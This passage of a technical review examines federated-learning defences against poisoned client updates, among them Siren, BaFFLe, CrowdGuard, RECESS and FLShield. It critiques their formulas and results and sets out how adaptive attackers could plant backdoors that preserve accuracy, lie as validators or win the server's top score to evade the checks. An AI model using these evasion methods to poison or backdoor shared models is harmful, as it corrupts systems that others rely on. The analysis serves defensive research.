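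This is why Siren can work when most clients are malicious. Guo and colleagues assume only that at least one client is honest, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta do for Zeno. Like Zeno, Siren then depends on the server's own examples. Guo and colleagues recommend that the root test set follow the overall distribution of the clients' data, but they say the server doesn't know this distribution, so an operator would have to guess it. In their experiments, they drew the 100 images at random from the full training set before dividing the rest among the clients. This gives the server a representative sample even when each client's data is unusual.

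A hundred images are enough to detect large differences in overall accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 100 random images has a standard error of about 3.6 points. A 10-point threshold tolerates errors of that size, and Guo and colleagues found that thresholds from 2 to 20 points gave similar results.

But a hundred images from ten classes include only about ten coats. If an honest model recognises eight of them and a poisoned model recognises none, this lowers the poisoned model's overall accuracy by only eight points, which is within the threshold. Overall accuracy is therefore a weak signal of this kind of damage. The server's rules make the problem worse because, if honest clients raise alarms about the damage while the attackers stay silent, the small difference leads the server to reject the alarms and accept the attackers, unless the angle check excludes some of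 them.

Guo and colleagues say that their angle check, unlike FLTrust, uses only information from clients. The reference update does come from a client, but the server chooses it by its accuracy on the root test set. An unrepresentative root test set could therefore affect both checks, because the server could prefer the wrong client's model and then measure every other update against it.

### Going back a round, and banning clients

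When the server believes an alarm, it discards the current global model *g_t*, returns to the previous one and adds the accepted updates:

$$g_{t+1} = g_{t-1} + \sum_{i\in S_b}\alpha^{(i)}\,\Delta g^{(i)}_{t+1}$$

S_b is the set of clients the server considers honest, and α^(i) is the weight of client *i*. The formula is wrong because the clients measured their updates from *g_t*, but the server adds them to a different model.

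For example, in a model with a single parameter, the previous global model is 10 and an attack moves it to 7. In the same round, an honest client trained its own model from 10 to 11. It now raises an alarm and continues training from 11 to 12, so its update is 12 − 7 = 5. If every accepted client does the same, the formula gives a new global model of 10 + 5 = 15. This is 3 more than the honest clients' value of 12, because the server has in effect added the 3 that the attack subtracted.

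The fix is to measure the updates from the previous global model, which gives 10 + 2, or to average the accepted clients' models directly. Siren's good results suggest either that the software does something like this or that the error did little harm in the experiments. The pseudocode for CoSIFL has the same mismatch.

Siren can also count how many times the server judges each client malicious. Once a client's count exceeds 0.45 times the number of clients, the server bans it, rejecting its updates without testing them, which saves computation. With ten clients the limit is 4.5, so the fifth such judgment leads to a ban. If attackers poisoned every round and the server inspected every second round, a ban would take about ten rounds.

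Honest clients with unusual data can also collect marks, so banned clients can return. With some probability the server reconsiders a banned client, and each time it classifies the client as honest, it takes 0.5 off the count as an award. A client with five marks would need two awards to return. Guo and colleagues found that without the award, the ban worked best with a much higher limit, about 0.8 times the number of clients. With the award, a lower limit worked about as well.

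Tying the limit to the number of clients is odd, because a client's count grows with the number of rounds. With 200 clients, the limit would be 90, which no client could reach in these experiments' default of 40 rounds.

### Results

The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, ten clients and a small neural network. Each client trained for five passes over its data in every round. The non-IID split was similar to the ten-group one described earlier. The table gives the global model's accuracy when four of the ten clients were malicious.

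| Defence | Reversed updates, IID | Flipped labels, IID | Reversed updates, non-IID | Flipped labels, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.46% | 91.46% | 90.53% | 90.53% |
| Siren | 90.94% | 90.64% | 88.88% | 89.89% |
| Krum | 88.18% | 87.81% | 84.66% | 85.14% |
| Median | 68.80% | 79.09% | Below 80% | Below 80% |

Siren kept accuracy within one point of the no-attack level on IID data and within two points on non-IID data. Its lead over Krum is less certain. The paper reports Krum's accuracy as 89.47% in the introduction but 88.18% in the evaluation, and the higher figure would halve Siren's lead in the first column. The paper also says that Krum failed to defend the model effectively against flipped labels, although its accuracy of 87.81% is a good result. Krum's accuracy may have varied a lot from round to round, in which case a single figure would be a poor summary of its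 performance.

Guo and colleagues then raised the number of malicious clients to eight. Krum cannot run here, because its number of nearest neighbours, n − f − 2, would be zero. The median failed, but Siren still reached at least 84% accuracy on both IID and non-IID data. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the small amount of data from honest clients, since the two of them hold only about a fifth of the images. That is plausible, but a run with just those two clients would have shown how much the attack itself lowered accuracy.

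The results with 50 clients were similar. Siren worked with 40% and 80% malicious clients, while Krum and the median withstood only the reversed updates, and only at 40%. With 200 clients, Siren's accuracy stayed close to the level without an attack, although each client had only about 300 images. If a client kept 30 of them for testing, one image would change its accuracy by 3.3 points, nearly all of the 4-point threshold. Random variation must therefore have affected many alarms. Siren can tolerate this because the server runs its own test.

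On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues used the same simple network, which reached only 55.33% accuracy without an attack. These results are for ten clients with IID data.

| Defence | Reversed updates, 40% malicious | Reversed updates, 80% malicious | Flipped labels, 40% malicious | Flipped labels, 80% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.01% | 10.01% | 34.70% | 11.68% |
| Krum | 41.53% | Cannot run | 44.72% | Cannot run |
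| Median | 34.25% | 9.99% | 37.21% | 9.60% |
| Siren | 51.58% | 45.50% | 49.82% | 43.52% |

Siren did best in every column, and its lead over Krum was larger than on Fashion-MNIST. But a test of overall accuracy should detect these attacks easily. In the experiments with reversed updates, the malicious clients multiplied an honest update by −4. If all honest updates equal *u* and 40% of clients are malicious, the average is 0.6*u* − 1.6*u*, or −*u*, so the global model moves as far as it should but in the opposite direction. The server tests each client's model without any averaging, and a malicious client's model moves four times as far in that wrong direction.

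A targeted attack that changes the labels of one or a few classes should be harder to detect. Guo and colleagues measure its success by *misclassification confidence*, which is close to 1 when the model confidently gives the attacker's wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, the median gave 67.69% accuracy and a misclassification confidence of 1, so the attack succeeded completely with little effect on accuracy. Siren prevented the attack and reached 65.47% accuracy. It also prevented the attack on Fashion-MNIST with 10, 50 and 200 clients.

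This success is surprising for a defence based on overall accuracy. The likely explanation is that the server tests the client's model before averaging. In this attack, the malicious client enlarges its update to survive averaging, and until then the enlarged update may damage much more than the targeted class. Frequent false alarms would also help the defence, because the server would then test clients even when the global model's overall accuracy had barely changed. An attacker who sent updates of normal size would be a harder test.

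Guo and colleagues also tested whether Siren can repair a model that attackers have already corrupted. Ten clients trained for ten rounds without a defence while four of them sent reversed updates, and then the server switched the defence on. Siren brought the model back to normal accuracy, while Krum and the median did not.

The honest clients' own training probably explains this recovery. After one round of training, an honest client's model is better than the corrupted global model it started from. The client therefore raises an alarm and keeps training its own model, and the server builds the new global model from clients like this one. Going back one round can't explain the recovery, because the previous global model was corrupted too.

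Siren adds little overhead. A client that keeps 60 test images makes 120 extra predictions per round, compared with several thousand for a validator in the one-model-per-client version of FLShield, and it downloads no extra models. With ten clients, the server makes at most 1,000 predictions when it inspects all of them, and it also has to store an earlier global model. Training took about as many rounds as plain averaging without an attack.

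### Siren+ and differential privacy

The original Siren doesn't stop someone who sees an update from learning about the data behind it, for example through the gradient inversion attack that FLShield's designers tested. Siren+ adds *local differential privacy*, in which each client adds random noise to its training before it sends anything to the server. Guo and colleagues argue in *Siren+* (2024) that this noise interferes with the model analysis that most poisoning defences rely on, but not with alarms.

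Differential privacy limits how much one training example can change what others observe. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(X)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in S] + \delta$$

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including a particular photo can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

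In CoSIFL, Xie and colleagues describe the usual way to achieve this. At each training step, the client shortens its gradient to length *C* if it is longer, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. Shortening the gradient limits the data's influence on it, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The shortening also limits what an attacker can do with a large update, but only if the attacker follows the procedure.

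The noise can easily hide a gradient's direction. In a model with *d* parameters, the noise has a length of about σC√d. With a million parameters and σ = 1, that is about 1,000 times the length of the longest permitted gradient. If two honest clients had exactly the same gradient and each added noise of this size, the cosine between their noisy gradients would be about one in a million on average, with random variation of about one in a thousand. The angle would exceed 90° almost half the time, so Siren's angle check would be little better than chance. Real updates combine many training steps, over which some of the noise cancels, but the example shows why defences that compare updates have trouble with differential privacy.

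An alarm avoids this problem because the client measures accuracy on clean test data and adds no noise to its answer. Noise can still interfere with alarms, however, because the models that the client tests contain it. With ten equally weighted clients, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the global model by a factor of about three, while the client's own model keeps all of its noise. The client's model may then be so inaccurate that a moderately poisoned global model looks good by comparison. Noise also lowers the accuracy of the individual models that the server tests. If clients choose different privacy levels, as CoSIFL allows, an honest client that wants more privacy could score 10 points below the most accurate model and be excluded from the round.

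Alarms without noise also create a gap in the privacy guarantee. Changing one image in a client's private test set can change its alarm, and noise in training does not protect the test images. One bit per round reveals little, but a strict guarantee would have to cover it. The standard remedy is for the client to randomly send the wrong bit, with a probability of about 27% for ε = 1. Even with no attack and no honest mistakes, ten clients would then all be silent in only about 4% of rounds, and the server would have to inspect the clients in nearly all other rounds.

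Guo and colleagues report that Siren+ withstands a higher share of malicious clients than earlier defences and protects against inference attacks. Xie and colleagues independently tested it as a comparison for CoSIFL on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Siren+ defended well against untargeted attacks when 10% or 40% of clients were malicious. It still reduced the damage when 80% were malicious and the data was strongly non-IID, where Krum and the median failed completely. Against a targeted attack, only Siren+ and CoSIFL kept misclassification confidence low throughout training. Siren+ also recovered after ten undefended rounds, although this test had only one malicious client in ten.

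The privacy experiment tested CoSIFL itself with *membership inference* attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. Xie and colleagues measured success as the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random example from outside that data. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without noise, the values on CIFAR-10 were well above 0.74. At noise levels of 1.0 and higher, all three attacks were close to guessing.

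CoSIFL did somewhat better than Siren+ when 80% of clients were malicious, and it recovered faster. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the way it pays clients. A client's share of the reward is proportional to the product of its batch size, how typical its data is and how reliable its alarms are. Two clients with equal batch sizes and equally typical data, but alarm reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, would receive 60% and 40% of the reward. But CoSIFL also differs from Siren+ in its alarm rule and server procedure, so the comparison doesn't show that the payments caused the improvement.

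## Client votes and server test updates

In Siren, a single alarm makes the server test the clients on its own root test set, and it uses the results to decide which clients to accept. Other schemes have no root test set and use the clients' reports to decide. They differ mainly in whether clients examine a small group of updates, the finished global model, or each client's model separately.

### Votes on groups of updates

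Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, described a scheme of this kind four years before FLShield introduced its validators. It adds four steps to a round:

1. The server shuffles the updates and averages them in small groups. Each average gives a *sub-model*.
2. It sends each sub-model to a few clients whose own updates are not in it.
3. These clients test the sub-model on their own data and report one bit per class, which states whether it classifies that class well enough.
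4. The server reduces the weight of a sub-model according to the number of clients that report a fault.

The reports are bits because a malicious tester could otherwise claim an enormous number of correct answers for a poisoned sub-model. If *r* of a sub-model's *e* testers report a fault, and *r* is at least 1, its weight is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; v\left[1-\left(\frac{2(r-1)}{e-2}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

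with *v* = 0.5. With ten testers, one report halves the weight, three reduce it to 0.375 and five reduce it to zero.

As with loss scoring, the testers can detect a backdoor only if it also harms ordinary predictions. Zhao and colleagues expect such harm because an attacker usually multiplies a poisoned update so that it survives averaging. If the attacker multiplies it by 50 for a round with 50 clients, the update is five times too strong for a sub-model of ten updates and ruins the sub-model's accuracy. In their test with a factor of 10, the attack preserved accuracy and planted the backdoor only when the sub-model contained exactly ten updates. Several attackers working together could each use a smaller factor and be harder to detect.

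The experiments covered label flipping on MNIST and on network-traffic records, and a backdoor on CIFAR-10 that makes the model label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. When one of ten sub-models was poisoned, a single report reduced the attack's success rate to about 15%, and two reports reduced it to 10%.

Zhao and colleagues don't report TPR or TNR. They calculate that if 10 of 100 clients are malicious and each sub-model has three testers, the probability that a poisoned sub-model gets three malicious testers is 0.0003. But malicious testers can also report faults in clean sub-models. With groups of ten, about 27% of clean sub-models would have one malicious tester, who could halve the sub-model's weight, and another 3% would have at least two, who could remove the sub-model.

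Grouping also penalises honest clients that are grouped with attackers. In the same example, only a third of the groups would be free of malicious updates, and with 40 malicious clients only 0.4% would be.

For non-IID data, clients first tell the server which classes they have enough examples of, and the server chooses testers accordingly. A malicious client could exploit this by claiming to hold a rare class that few others can test.

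### BaFFLe: votes on the global model

Many systems use *secure aggregation*, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects the clients' data but prevents the server from testing individual updates or groups of its choosing. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) therefore has clients judge the new global model, which everyone receives anyway.

In each round, the server picks ten clients at random as voters and sends them the new model and the last 21 accepted ones. For each class, a voter measures how many of that class's examples the model assigns to other classes, and how many examples from other classes it assigns to this one. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates, and the voter calculates how each changes from one model to the next. It then compares the latest changes with earlier ones using the *local outlier factor*, which measures how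 isolated a point is from its nearest neighbours. If the latest changes are more isolated than recent ones were on average, the voter votes to reject the model.

The server rejects the model if at least *q* voters say so. This number is the *quorum*. A low quorum lets a few malicious or mistaken voters reject a clean model, and a high one lets a poisoned model through when some honest voters fail to notice the damage. Suppose *m* of *n* voters are malicious, a share *a* of the honest voters wrongly rejects clean models, and a share *b* misses poisoned ones. A quorum that prevents both errors must satisfy

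$$m + a(n-m) < q \le (1-b)(n-m)$$

If two of ten voters are malicious, one honest voter wrongly rejects clean models, and four honest voters miss poisoned ones, a quorum of four reject votes separates clean models from poisoned ones. No quorum can do this when three voters are malicious and the other seven have similar error rates.

In Andreina and colleagues' hardest test, up to half of the voters missed a poisoned model. They estimate that BaFFLe could tolerate up to three malicious voters out of ten at that miss rate, but this estimate leaves out honest voters who reject clean models. Because voters are selected at random, some rounds will exceed that limit. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, about one round in nine will have at least four malicious voters.

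The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST with 3,550. Ten clients contributed to each round, and a single attacker submitted poisoned updates, so lying votes had almost no effect. With a quorum of five on CIFAR-10, the voters rejected 2–3% of clean models and missed no poisoned ones. When the server judged the models alone, using its own small dataset, it rejected 11–19% of clean models. If ten voters each independently rejected clean models 15% of the time, five or more would reject the same clean model in only 1% of rounds. The observed 2–3% was higher, probably because several voters wrongly reject the same unusual but harmless model.

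Andreina and colleagues tried quorums from three to nine and recommend five to seven for CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, the quorum made no difference, but the length of the history did. Voters who compared the new model with about ten earlier ones missed every poisoned model, while those who used about twenty missed none. The error rates come from few cases. The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with about ten poisoned rounds per setting, and zero misses in ten is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 25%.

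When voters reject the global model, the server discards the whole round and goes back to the previous model, so one attacker can waste the work of nine honest clients. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server cannot identify the attacker, who can return in a later round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and always poison their updates, only a third of rounds will be free of poisoned updates. With 20 malicious clients, the share falls below 10%. An attacker who only wants to stop training can therefore send crude updates that voters are sure to reject.

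A server could count how often each client contributes to a rejected round. In the example with 10 malicious clients, perfect voting would reject every round that includes a given attacker but only 63% of the rounds that include a given honest client, so the counts would differ noticeably after enough rounds. An attacker who poisoned only occasionally would be much harder to identify.

### CrowdGuard: votes based on hidden layers

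An attacker can train a backdoored model to give normal answers on ordinary inputs, which defeats tests based on accuracy. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) argue that the backdoor must still change some of the model's internal activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In their system, every client inspects these activations in every other client's model.

To protect privacy, the inspection runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. FLShield blends updates for the same purpose. The sealed area keeps the models secret, but a malicious client can still supply false data, as in *SLVR*.

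A client runs its own examples through the old global model and each submitted model, and measures how far each layer's activations have moved. It then divides these distances by those for its own model, which it assumes to be clean. If a layer's activations moved by 2 units in its own model and by 3 in another, the ratio is 1.5, and subtracting 1 and squaring gives 0.25. A ratio of 3 gives 4, so this step makes large differences stand out. The client averages the results separately for each class and reduces them to one number per model.

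If all models are clean, the numbers above and below the median should have similar spreads. The client checks this with several statistical tests. If the tests show a significant difference, the client sorts the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as poisoned and repeats the process on the rest. Repetition helps when attackers plant different backdoors, because the poisoned models would not form one cluster.

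Each client then sends the server a ballot with one bit per model. The server sorts the ballots into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one. Counting votes separately for each model would be more fragile, because if 49 of 100 voters lie in favour of a poisoned model, mistakes by two honest voters give it a majority. CrowdGuard can discard the 49 similar ballots first, as long as most clients are honest.

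The default experiment used CIFAR-10, 20 clients and 9 attackers. Rieger and colleagues varied the data distribution, the type of backdoor, the amount of poisoned data and the number of clients, and report a TPR and TNR of 100% in almost every setting. Even when ten clients each held a different class, CrowdGuard identified all four attackers. The exception was the first round from an untrained model, where the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, CrowdGuard accepted every model, but the table gives a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, which would mean that it rejected every model. The backdoor did not take hold in that round anyway.

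CrowdGuard's designers also tested the two earlier schemes against an attacker who keeps the poisoned model close to the global one. Backdoor accuracy was 80% without a defence, 100% with Zhao and colleagues' scheme and 0% with CrowdGuard. In a separate test over several rounds, backdoor accuracy was 80% with BaFFLe. These results support the argument for looking inside the model, as CrowdGuard does, but they come from the designers of the competing method.

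CrowdGuard can remove individual attackers and keep the rest of the round, which BaFFLe cannot do. However, every client has to download and test every model. Testing 20 small models in the sealed area took about 30 seconds. This workload is reasonable for a group of hospitals but would be difficult with thousands of phones.

### RECESS: test updates from the server

Two other methods are presented as proactive but do not ask clients to judge a model. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes RECESS, in which the server sends each client a specially made update and observes the response. Unlike a Siren alarm, this test starts with the server and examines the client.

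The server takes the client's last update, shortens it to length 1 and changes its direction slightly, until the cosine similarity with the original is 0.95. It sends the result as though it were the round's combined update. The client trains from there and returns a new update *g*. If *S* is the cosine similarity between the test update and the reply, the reply's *abnormality* is

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} -S\,\lVert g\rVert & \text{if } S<0\\ -S/\lVert g\rVert & \text{if } S\ge 0\end{cases}$$

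A reply in roughly the same direction has a negative abnormality, and a reply in the opposite direction has a positive one that grows with its length. Each client starts with a trust score of 1, and the server subtracts 0.1 × α after each test. A reply of length 2 with a cosine of −0.5 has an abnormality of 1, so ten such replies bring the score to zero and exclude the client. Scores rise only after a run of good replies, which makes it harder for an attacker to regain trust by pausing the attack. The published pseudocode differs from the formula in that it divides by the length even when *S* is negative. With the pseudocode, an attacker could look less abnormal by sending a larger update.

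The server weights each client by *e* raised to its trust score. A client whose score has fallen to 0.1 still has about 41% of the weight of a client with a score of 1, so most of the protection must come from excluding clients.

Yan and colleagues expect honest clients to reply consistently, even those with unusual data, because they keep training on the same local data. The attackers they consider calculate their updates from other clients' updates, so small changes can produce very different replies. This distinction is useful for non-IID data, where methods such as Krum exclude honest outliers. But a malicious client that trains normally on coats labelled "shirt" also keeps training on the same data, and may reply as consistently as an honest one.

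The main experiments test untargeted attacks with 20% of clients malicious and report accuracy rather than TPR and TNR. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, accuracy under an attack tailored to the server's aggregation rule was 60.4% with RECESS, 46.4% with FLTrust and 29.7% with the median. Plain averaging without an attack reached 66.1%. Against a weaker attack, the trimmed mean did better than RECESS, reaching 64.4% compared with 60.9%.

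The *Appendix of RECESS* says that about ten of the 500 to 1,500 training rounds are usually enough for testing. It also calls RECESS the first proactive detection method, but that is true only in this sense of "proactive", since Guo and colleagues had used the word for Siren two years earlier.

### Waffle: screening before training

*Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) presents Waffle, which screens clients before the first round. A Siren client, by contrast, needs a trained model before it can raise an alarm. In Waffle, each client sends the server a short summary of the frequencies in its data. For images, these frequencies show how much of the content is fine detail and how much is broad shapes.

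The server trains a detector in advance on public data. To do this, it simulates many clients, adds noise or blur to the data of half of them, and teaches the detector to recognise the summaries from that half. The detector judges each real client separately, so it can work even when most clients are malicious. For the summary, Licciardi and colleagues prefer the wavelet scattering transform to the more familiar Fourier transform, because nobody can simply reverse it to recover the original data.

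Waffle covers only noise and blur, which are as likely to come from a damaged sensor as from an attacker. Changing a label from "coat" to "shirt" leaves the picture unchanged, so a summary of the images can't reveal the change. An attacker could also summarise clean data and then train on different data.

*TriGuard-FL* moves the screening to the clients, which, before training, discard examples that differ too much from a shared reference. It has the same weakness, since an attacker can skip the screening.

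### Clients that check the server

Most of these schemes trust the server to combine updates correctly and act on clients' reports, so a dishonest server could ignore an alarm or miscount the votes. CrowdGuard is an exception, because its server also works inside a sealed area, and clients verify the code there before they send their models. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, lists auditing and decentralisation among the defences against malicious servers, and recent work gives clients several ways to check the server themselves.

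One approach is to prove that the server added the updates correctly. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino, 2025) uses cryptographic tags that can be combined in the same way as the updates. Clients can check the server's result against the combined tag without seeing each other's updates. *EIFL* (2026) also lets clients verify the result, and proves that a forged result has only a negligible chance of passing. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest, while the others may drop updates or send out wrong models.

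These proofs show only that the server added the clients' updates correctly. The result passes verification even if one of those updates is poisoned, so a system would still need a defence against malicious clients.

A server can also harm a client by choosing whose updates to combine. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) studies a server, which it calls the orchestrator, that averages updates honestly for most clients but computes a separate average for its target. In the simplest case, the server keeps sending the target its own model back. The model then memorises the target's data, which makes membership inference easier. On MNIST, the attack's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.51, close to guessing, to 0.70.

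To detect this, the target puts a mark in its own update and checks whether the mark survives in the model it receives. Honest averaging should dilute it. El Mestari and colleagues tried three marks:

- **Flipped labels.** The client relabels some examples of its rarest class. It becomes suspicious if the returned model reproduces the false labels almost as well as its own model did.
- **A backdoor.** The client adds a small patch to some images and trains its model to give them a chosen label. It then checks how often the returned model does the same.
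- **A fingerprint.** The client adds a secret list of small numbers to its update and measures how strongly the returned model contains it.

The clients do not need to communicate with one another. The table gives the results with five clients, one of them a target. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks that lead to a warning). The percentage in brackets is the share of honest cases that led to a false warning. It is calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of honest and malicious cases, an assumption that roughly fits the reported accuracies.

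| Dataset | Flipped labels | Backdoor | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 (0%) | 0.67 (80%) | 0.80 (50%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 (96%) | 0.91 (16%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.77 (59%) | 0.67 (93%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 0.97 (6%) | 0.72 (76%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.86 (32%) | 0.72 (70%) | 1.00 (0%) |

A client that always raised a warning would get an F1 score of 0.67 on such balanced cases, so several of these results are hardly better than no test at all. The paper's abstract gives F1 scores of "up to 0.7", which understates the results of the fingerprint, which had perfect scores on four datasets. The backdoor test reached 95–98% accuracy with the best threshold, but a client would have to find that threshold without knowing which rounds were honest.

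The fingerprint and the flipped labels gave a warning in the first round, and the backdoor did so in the first or second. Detection was harder when the server combined the updates of three targets, because averaging them dilutes each mark. With three targets, flipped labels worked best, and the fingerprint failed on every dataset except MNIST, where it took eight rounds.

Marks can also reduce the model's accuracy. When 10 of 20 clients relabelled 35% of their rarest class, accuracy on PathMNIST fell by about 2 points, while relabelling 10% had a negligible effect. El Mestari and colleagues also point out that an honest server that uses Krum or the trimmed mean to defend against malicious clients may mistake a client's test, whether flipped labels or a backdoor, for a real attack and exclude the client.

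## Attackers who know the defence

Most of the attackers described so far behave the same way whatever defence they face. Real attackers may know the defence, because its designers have published it and some systems let anyone join as a client. A fair test therefore uses an *adaptive* attacker, who knows the server's rule for accepting and rejecting updates. In FLShield and Siren, this attacker must also control the malicious clients' reports, since a false test result can protect a poisoned update.

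An adaptive attacker has to do damage and avoid detection at the same time. A malicious client can easily do damage by sending huge random numbers, or avoid detection by sending an honest update, but doing both is harder. A useful test of a defence therefore measures the most damage that attackers can do while still passing its checks.

Researchers also use "adaptive" for weaker tests. The adaptive attack on SafeFL, for example, is older than SafeFL, so it can't have been designed against it, whereas the one on *SLVR* was as strong as the attackers' assumed abilities allowed. Results depend on what attackers can see. In some tests, they see every honest update, which few real attackers could obtain. Surviving such a test is good evidence for a defence, but a defence that fails it may still work in practice.

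### FLShield and lying validators

Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield against attackers who know how it works and send false reports when the server picks them as validators. These attackers can also estimate what honest validators will report, an assumption that favours the attackers. Their reports have to resemble honest ones to pass the outlier filter, and lift malicious representative models into the top half of the ranking. These aims conflict because bigger lies change the ranking more but are easier to detect.

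The tests used two kinds of attacker. The "adaptive" one searches numerically for reports that balance the two aims. The "advanced" one starts from its true results and tries to change them as little as possible. Each cell of the table shows the TPR, TNR and effect on the model for CIFAR-10, all in per cent. The effect is measured by recall on automobiles for label flipping (higher is better) and by backdoor accuracy for the backdoor (lower is better).

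| FLShield version | Attack | No false reports | Adaptive | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per client | Automobile to truck | 100 / 86.67 / 83.60 | 100 / 86.67 / 84.80 | 100 / 86.67 / 83.70 |
| One model per client | Distributed backdoor | 100 / 86.67 / 1.69 | 100 / 86.67 / 1.48 | 100 / 86.67 / 1.87 |
| Clusters | Automobile to truck | 100 / 91 / 81.10 | 100 / 90.75 / 83.10 | 100 / 90.75 / 81.60 |
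| Clusters | Distributed backdoor | 100 / 100 / 1.73 | 100 / 100 / 1.72 | 90 / 90 / 2.47 |

The lies had no effect on detection in the version with one model per client. They succeeded only against the cluster version, and only when the advanced attacker was protecting a backdoor. Kabir and colleagues explain that a backdoor leaves a smaller gap between honest and malicious scores than label flipping does, so a small lie can occasionally close it.

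TPR and TNR both fell by ten points in that case. This would happen if the server had formed one honest and one malicious cluster but picked the malicious one in a tenth of the rounds, accepting only malicious updates in those rounds. Backdoor accuracy was still only 2.47% at the end of training, but it may have been higher for a few rounds before honest updates weakened the backdoor.

These results depend on the outlier filter. Kabir and colleagues repeated the label-flipping test with the advanced attacker and no filter. TPR fell from 100% to 10%, TNR from 86.67% to 26.67%, and recall on automobiles from 83.40% to 15.70%. At these rates, in a round with 25 clients, 10 of them malicious, the server accepted nine malicious updates and four honest ones. Malicious clients therefore supplied 69% of the accepted updates, compared with 40% under plain averaging, where recall was 50.65%. Without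 the filter to check the validators, client validation was worse than no defence, because lying validators could exclude honest clients.

The filter works only if most validators are honest. If the server drew 15 validators at random from those 25 clients, malicious validators would outnumber honest ones in about one round in ten.

### What the FLShield tests leave out

In both tests, the attackers adapted only their reports. They produced their updates with ordinary label flipping or an ordinary backdoor, and did not optimise them against FLShield's score, which is the lowest class average after blending. The closest experiment varied only the number of poisoned examples in the backdoor attack. An attacker who shaped the whole update might find a better compromise between damage and rank.

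Adapting both the update and the validators' lies could also be more effective than adapting either alone. A milder update leaves a smaller gap in the scores, so malicious validators can close it with smaller lies, which the filter is less likely to detect. The backdoor result for the cluster version suggests that the size of the gap matters, since the lies worked only where it was already small.

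The tests also leave out the loan records, where FLShield performed worst against a backdoor. They don't cover a class that few honest validators have examples of, where fewer honest reports would contradict the false ones.

The published formula for the adaptive attacker is also flawed, because it squares the scores that the attacker wants to raise, so a score of −0.4 counts as much as one of +0.4. If a malicious model starts with a negative score, the search may push the score further down, which helps the defence. The advanced attacker is therefore the more convincing test, unless the software implements something different from the formula.

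### What Siren assumes about alarms and scores

Guo and colleagues assume that attackers don't know the server's rule. They say Siren can also withstand adaptive attacks, but they left such attacks out of the 2021 experiments for lack of space. They argue that tampering must show up either in the update or in the accuracy of the resulting model, and that attackers can hardly hide both.

Guo and colleagues have in mind the adaptive attacks of Fang and colleagues, which target rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean. They expect Siren to catch these attacks because the attacks greatly reduce accuracy and produce updates that point away from honest ones. An attack designed against Siren need not do either. A backdoor can leave accuracy on normal inputs almost unchanged, and Guo and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that degrade the global model's performance.

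An attack can also succeed without reversing the honest direction. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested one that adds a disturbance at right angles to that direction, and it completely defeated centred clipping on three datasets. The paper did not test Siren, but Siren's angle check excludes only updates more than 90° from the best client's.

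The server tests nothing when no client raises an alarm, but clients can also miss an attack because they can't know how good the global model would have been without it. Suppose that early in training a client's own model scores 60% and a clean global model would score 75%. If attackers reduce the global model's score to 66%, it is still six points ahead of the client's own model. Siren requires a lead of only four points, so the client doesn't raise an alarm.

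Clients test each global model only at the start of the next round, so nobody tests the final one. If the last round began without alarms, the server also accepted that round's updates without testing them. The server could fix this by asking clients to test the final model after training ends.

False alarms can make the server exclude honest clients. Guo and colleagues reason that if the clients that raise alarms have very different accuracies, some of them must be honest, so the global model must be poisoned and no honest client would have stayed silent. The server therefore excludes all the silent clients without testing them. This reasoning fails if every alarm is false. Suppose the global model is sound, eight honest clients are silent, and the other two raise alarms and score 88% and 70% on the root test set. The server accepts only the client with 88% and goes back a round, even if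 the eight silent clients would all have scored 89%.

Malicious clients could cause this, but so could two honest clients with misleading test sets. Testing the silent clients as well would prevent it, but would require 800 extra predictions in this example. Guo and colleagues discuss deliberate false alarms but report no experiment in which attackers choose their alarms to exploit the server's rule.

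The server also relies on the best-scoring client being honest, because it uses that client as the standard for both accuracy and direction. But a backdoored model may also score well, since the score only measures accuracy on 100 clean images. If four of ten clients send such models and all ten are equally accurate, a malicious client will have the top score in about 40% of the inspected rounds, and the server will then measure honest updates against a malicious one. A fair test of Siren would therefore let attackers try to get the top score. It would also measure how much damage they can do while staying within 10 points of the best client's accuracy and 90° of its direction.

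Banning repeat offenders helps only if attackers keep the same identity. Kabir and colleagues assume that each fake client leaves after it attacks and a new one replaces it. This doesn't affect FLShield, because it evaluates every round separately. In Siren, a client that attacks once and leaves would never reach the limit for a ban.

### How test conditions change the results

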